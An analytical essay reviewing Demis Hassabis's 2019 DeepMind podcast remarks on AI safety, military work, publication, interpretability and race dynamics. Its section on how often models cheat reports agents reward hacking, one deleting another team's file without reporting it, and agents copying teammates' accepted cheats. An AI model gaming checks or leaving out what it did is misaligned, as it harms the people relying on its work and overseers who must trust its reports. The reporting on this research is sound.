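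Carrying out such a plan in a commercial product is slow. In an interview with Wiblin, Shah said that any safety feature in Gemini is subject to hundreds of interacting constraints, and that changing one can unpredictably affect the others.

### How often current models cheat

Researchers now usually call specification gaming by AI agents "reward hacking". Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent", which is very close to Leike's remark on the podcast. Reward hacking is hard to measure because human inspectors and AI judges both miss cases. To address this, Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one.

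In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case similar to Krakovna's vase example. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting this.

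The table combines figures from the tracker with those that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
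| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Google DeepMind, whose researchers did much to define the problem, had the worst result that InternetUA reports, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, although its Gemini 4 models do far better. The exact rates depend on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios. A different set could change the order of models with similar scores, but it probably couldn't close a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. OpenAI's low figures suggest that a developer can do a lot to discourage cheating, whatever method OpenAI uses.

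Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This matters for Google DeepMind in particular because it now lets groups of agents run experiments for future Gemini models.

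Deleting a file is a small harm, but Cawley (2026) gives the reason to care about it in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Evidence for that worry is growing, and InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

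## What Demis Hassabis told listeners about risk and responsibility

Fry raised safety late in her episode 8 interview with Hassabis, after he had told her that with AGI "almost anything might be possible within the laws of physics". She said the ambition was exciting but caution was also needed.

According to DeepMind's transcript, Hassabis replied with technical questions about how to make sure that AGI systems do exactly what people want, how to program in human values and how to specify goals. He said these questions worried people like Nick Bostrom, and that Shane Legg led a DeepMind team working on them. He didn't explain what Bostrom feared, so a listener new to the subject would not have learned that it included human extinction.

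Hassabis expected to see a lot more of this safety research "over the next decade or two", that is, until between 2029 and 2039. He now expects AGI around 2030, so the research might finish a year before AGI arrives or nine years after. Fry didn't ask what DeepMind would do if AGI came first, and Hassabis didn't say.

### The promise on military and surveillance work

Fry asked about bad actors, who might ruin things however careful DeepMind was. Hassabis said that AI systems were still too limited to be very dangerous. He added that DeepMind had committed to staying out of some applications, such as military and surveillance ones. He thought these would be bad for society and said "we certainly wouldn't do it ourselves".

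He had good grounds for saying so in 2019. The founders had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the understanding that its technology would not be used in weapons. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. That year Google also decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for using AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees had signed a petition against it and at least 13 had resigned, according to TechSpot.

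After Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Hassabis's statement to Fry was broader than these principles, which left Google free to do other military work, such as cybersecurity, and to help with surveillance that stayed within those norms.

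In February 2025 Google dropped both exclusions. Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI was becoming as common as mobile phones, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". This is a much weaker commitment than a ban on weapons work, which outsiders can check, because only Google knows how it weighed the benefits and risks of a contract.

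Hassabis told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed." He gave two reasons for the new policy: capable models were now available from many companies and countries, and Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited" because Western democratic values were under threat. These reasons conflict, since Google is not uniquely suited to supply what many others also offer. His argument may hold for the example he gave, defence against cyber and biological attacks, where Google may well have rare expertise. It is harder to see how it covers general military use of Gemini. He also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

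A year later Google (2026) still named the revised principles as the guide to its AI work, and the company was moving closer to the military. TechSpot reports that at a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, its vice-president of global affairs, said it was "leaning more" into national security, and Hassabis said he was comfortable with that. In April hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

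Google signed anyway, and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names it among eight companies whose AI the US military will use on classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, and only Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Google therefore had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

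But US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a contract for any lawful purpose doesn't exclude the one use Hassabis says he still opposes. A supplier also can't easily see what the military does with a model on a classified network. Alex Turner, a DeepMind alignment researcher who campaigned against the deal and then resigned, says its wording on such uses isn't binding. Google still turns down some military work, and it stopped bidding for a drone contract this year.

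Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently, the kind of project Hassabis had described to Fry. In her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she called it "a fantasy world where AI can help decarbonize grids".

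Hassabis's statement to listeners about military work is no longer true. He presented misuse as something other people might do with DeepMind's ideas, and treated the company's own restraint as settled. That restraint depended on Google, and DeepMind's standing there may have weakened since. Kavukcuoglu, who replaced Hassabis in August, became a senior vice-president under Pichai without the title of chief executive, and some employees saw this as a further loss of influence, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

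### Publishing everything, with a doubt about danger

Earlier in the interview, when Fry brought up competitive advantage, Hassabis said DeepMind had "always published everything we've done". He said peer review exposed the work to expert scrutiny, and a field moves faster when people share ideas. He wasn't worried about competitors, because by the time a paper came out DeepMind should already be one or two ideas further on.

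Hassabis wondered whether free exchange of research was still right for dangerous applications, because other people might use a published algorithm for things that DeepMind would never have agreed to. He suggested learning from biology, where scientists, regulators and the public had spent decades working out rules for research on viruses, embryos and gene editing.

DeepMind later restricted publication, largely for the reason he had dismissed. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made approval harder to get, to stop rivals from benefiting. One former employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it suppresses security research,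 and DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

AlphaFold went through a similar change. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 along with the paper in 2021. In 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code, and hundreds of scientists complained that they could not check or build on the results. DeepMind released the code six months later, for non-commercial use.

Hassabis's argument that speed is the best protection works for a laboratory that is comfortably ahead, but it is much less convincing when several rivals can turn a paper into a product within months. Commercial secrecy also harms safety, because outside researchers lose the chance to find mistakes in the most important systems. The biological rules he admired were instead meant to hold back dangerous details while leaving the rest of the science open.

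### Brain scans and proofs for neural networks

Hassabis also hoped that people would understand AI systems well enough to control them. DeepMind had a project called virtual brain analytics, inspired by the fMRI scanners that show which parts of a person's brain are active during a task. He wanted to do the equivalent for artificial neural networks and expected "a much better understanding" within a few years.

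The comparison is good, and in some ways a network is easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every artificial neuron, switch some off and run the same input again. But seeing which neurons are active doesn't reveal what they are doing, and a large model has far too many to inspect one at a time.

This field is now called interpretability, and a full episode of the podcast covered it on 10 July 2026, with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's work on it. Google DeepMind advertised the episode as covering both the "surprising, elegant structures" inside networks and the "inherent limits of looking under the hood". Hassabis did not mention such limits in 2019.

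Nanda's team had run into some of these limits the year before, when it tried to detect harmful requests from users with sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools in the field. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a short list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A linear probe, which is much simpler, did better, especially on kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. A probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each part of the model's internal activity and adds up the result. It can flag a harmful request without explaining how the model works, and that is often enough to be useful. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

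The July episode also included ten minutes on monitoring a model's written reasoning and almost fourteen on auditing models for safety. So Hassabis was right that researchers would understand these systems better by now, but they rely on several partial checks, none of which works like a scanner that reveals what a system will do.

He also hoped for mathematical proofs about how to limit a system. DeepMind researchers, Kohli among them, trained small image classifiers for which they could prove, for many pictures, that no tiny change to the pixels would alter the answer. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will act as its designers intend. One obstacle is the model's size. Another is the specification problem: a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and people don't have one for "what we want". Proofs of narrower limits are more realistic. An engineer might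 prove that a program has no route to the internet, but the proof wouldn't cover what the program would do if someone gave it one.

### Why Hassabis wanted to be in the lead

When Fry asked whether other technology companies were following DeepMind on ethics, Hassabis said the company had helped to create the Partnership on AI, an industry forum, and had funded academic posts at arm's length. It was also in regular contact with outside groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (closed in 2024). But he thought DeepMind's example would matter only while it was near the front technically. Otherwise, he asked, "why would anyone listen to what you have to say on the ethics front"?

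This point is partly about credibility, and it is reasonable. Governments and rival companies pay more attention to people who build the leading systems, and a laboratory can't show that a safety method works on the most capable models without access to such a model.

The better argument for a lead is that it gives a laboratory time. Hassabis came close to making this argument in the podcast's second season, in 2022, when he said that as AGI approached it might be best to pause improvements and bring in the world's best mathematicians to study the systems. A laboratory that is behind can't do much good by pausing, because the others will carry on.

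*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) gives a fuller version. The writer Scott Alexander would prefer a global pause, but wants a fallback in case governments don't agree to one. Under this plan, the companies that take alignment seriously stop together once they are close to superintelligence. They spend their whole joint lead (six months, for example) on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI, and release their system just before a less careful competitor would overtake them. If their safety-minded staff have all resigned by then, the companies may have no lead, or may waste it. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and defends it only as better than having no plan.

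But competitors react to a lead. Suppose one company is six months ahead and says it needs that time for safety. Its rivals have heard this before from companies they don't trust, so they work faster and cut the gap to two months. The first company now has to speed up too or accept a third of the time it planned for. Everyone reaches dangerous systems sooner, and most of the lead that was meant to allow for caution is gone.

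Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, thinks this is already happening. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar objection to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that the careful plan and an openly nationalistic one are the same in practice, because in both "we are the good guys" and must therefore build powerful AI first.

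Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, put the objection to the laboratories' staff on 8 October in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources, but rejects the claim that each company must get there first because only it will behave morally. He names Hassabis among the leaders who have often spoken about the risk and "have not done enough to address it". Bengio invites people to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

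No laboratory appears to have answered Bengio directly. By his account, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given speeches very similar to his at the UN Security Council the week before, so the disagreement is less about the danger than about whether insiders can reduce it.

Bengio was invited to brief the Security Council although he runs no frontier laboratory, which is evidence against part of Hassabis's argument. He earned that standing through technical work, so expertise matters, but being ahead in the race seems not to be necessary. Hassabis's argument about time is harder to dismiss, but it depends on a company actually stopping when the moment comes, which none has yet had to do.

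The Pentagon deal was a smaller test of the same idea. Google and Anthropic both had the technical standing that Hassabis wanted, but Google accepted much the same terms as other competitors, while Anthropic refused. Their standing gave both companies some room to choose, but it didn't determine what they chose. Hassabis told Fry that DeepMind was in the lead "for the moment", and its position has since slipped. Axios reported that by August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and several leading researchers had left for rivals.

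### The public's part, and the case for optimism

Fry asked Hassabis whether DeepMind needed public support or could go ahead without it. He said it was critical for everyone to discuss AI. The technical details might take a doctorate to follow, he said, but people could understand the consequences, and society had to decide how to use the technology and share its benefits fairly. He described the podcast as part of this effort, along with a series of public talks that DeepMind had held with the Royal Society.

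Hassabis didn't describe any way for the public to decide. Talks and podcasts let a company explain itself, but a listener who concluded from episode 8 that DeepMind should slow down could tell the company only through an email address or a Twitter hashtag. Google later changed its rule on weapons in a blog post.

Hassabis was "very optimistic about the future", mainly because he expected AI to arrive. Without it, he would have been pessimistic about climate change and inequality. He argued that solving such problems takes an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology, and he saw little sign of the first in politics. His example was cheap clean energy, which would also make fresh water affordable, since people already know how to desalinate seawater and the main obstacle is energy.

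The climate change example is persuasive because a better battery or solar panel could largely solve that problem. But the rules he wanted for AI, modelled on those in biology, would need companies and governments to cooperate. If people can't cooperate well enough to deal with climate change, it is not obvious why they would do better with a technology that several of them are racing to build.

### Fry's verdict and the trouble with company-made media

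At the end of the interview, Fry said she was normally sceptical, had little time for marketing talk and tended to roll her eyes at self-titled futurists. But after 12 months of "hanging around here", she had decided to "join Demis in being optimistic".

Her reasons were that AI was finally making fast progress after some 50 years of slow work, and that the researchers were asking profound questions, including about the pitfalls. The progress was real and has continued, but it is evidence that AI would become powerful, which both Bostrom's worry and Hassabis's hope assumed. The study of the dangers is only slightly reassuring, given that Hassabis expected the work to go on for another decade or two.

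In 2019, *DeepMind: The Podcast* made much less of the danger of AI than its own reading lists did. That makes it a poor target for the common suspicion that AI companies talk up the dangers to make their products sound impressive, to distract from present harms or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) rejects that suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and is probably right. He argues that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

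The more relevant criticism is that companies already influenced much of what the public heard about AI. In a 2018 study for the Reuters Institute, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A series commissioned by a company, with its own staff as guests, adds to that imbalance even if everyone in it is honest.

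It can also affect which questions an interviewer asks. The dispute over Project Maven had been in the news only a year earlier, and an outside interviewer would probably have asked Hassabis whether Google could overrule his promise on military work. Fry instead asked whether other companies were following DeepMind's lead.
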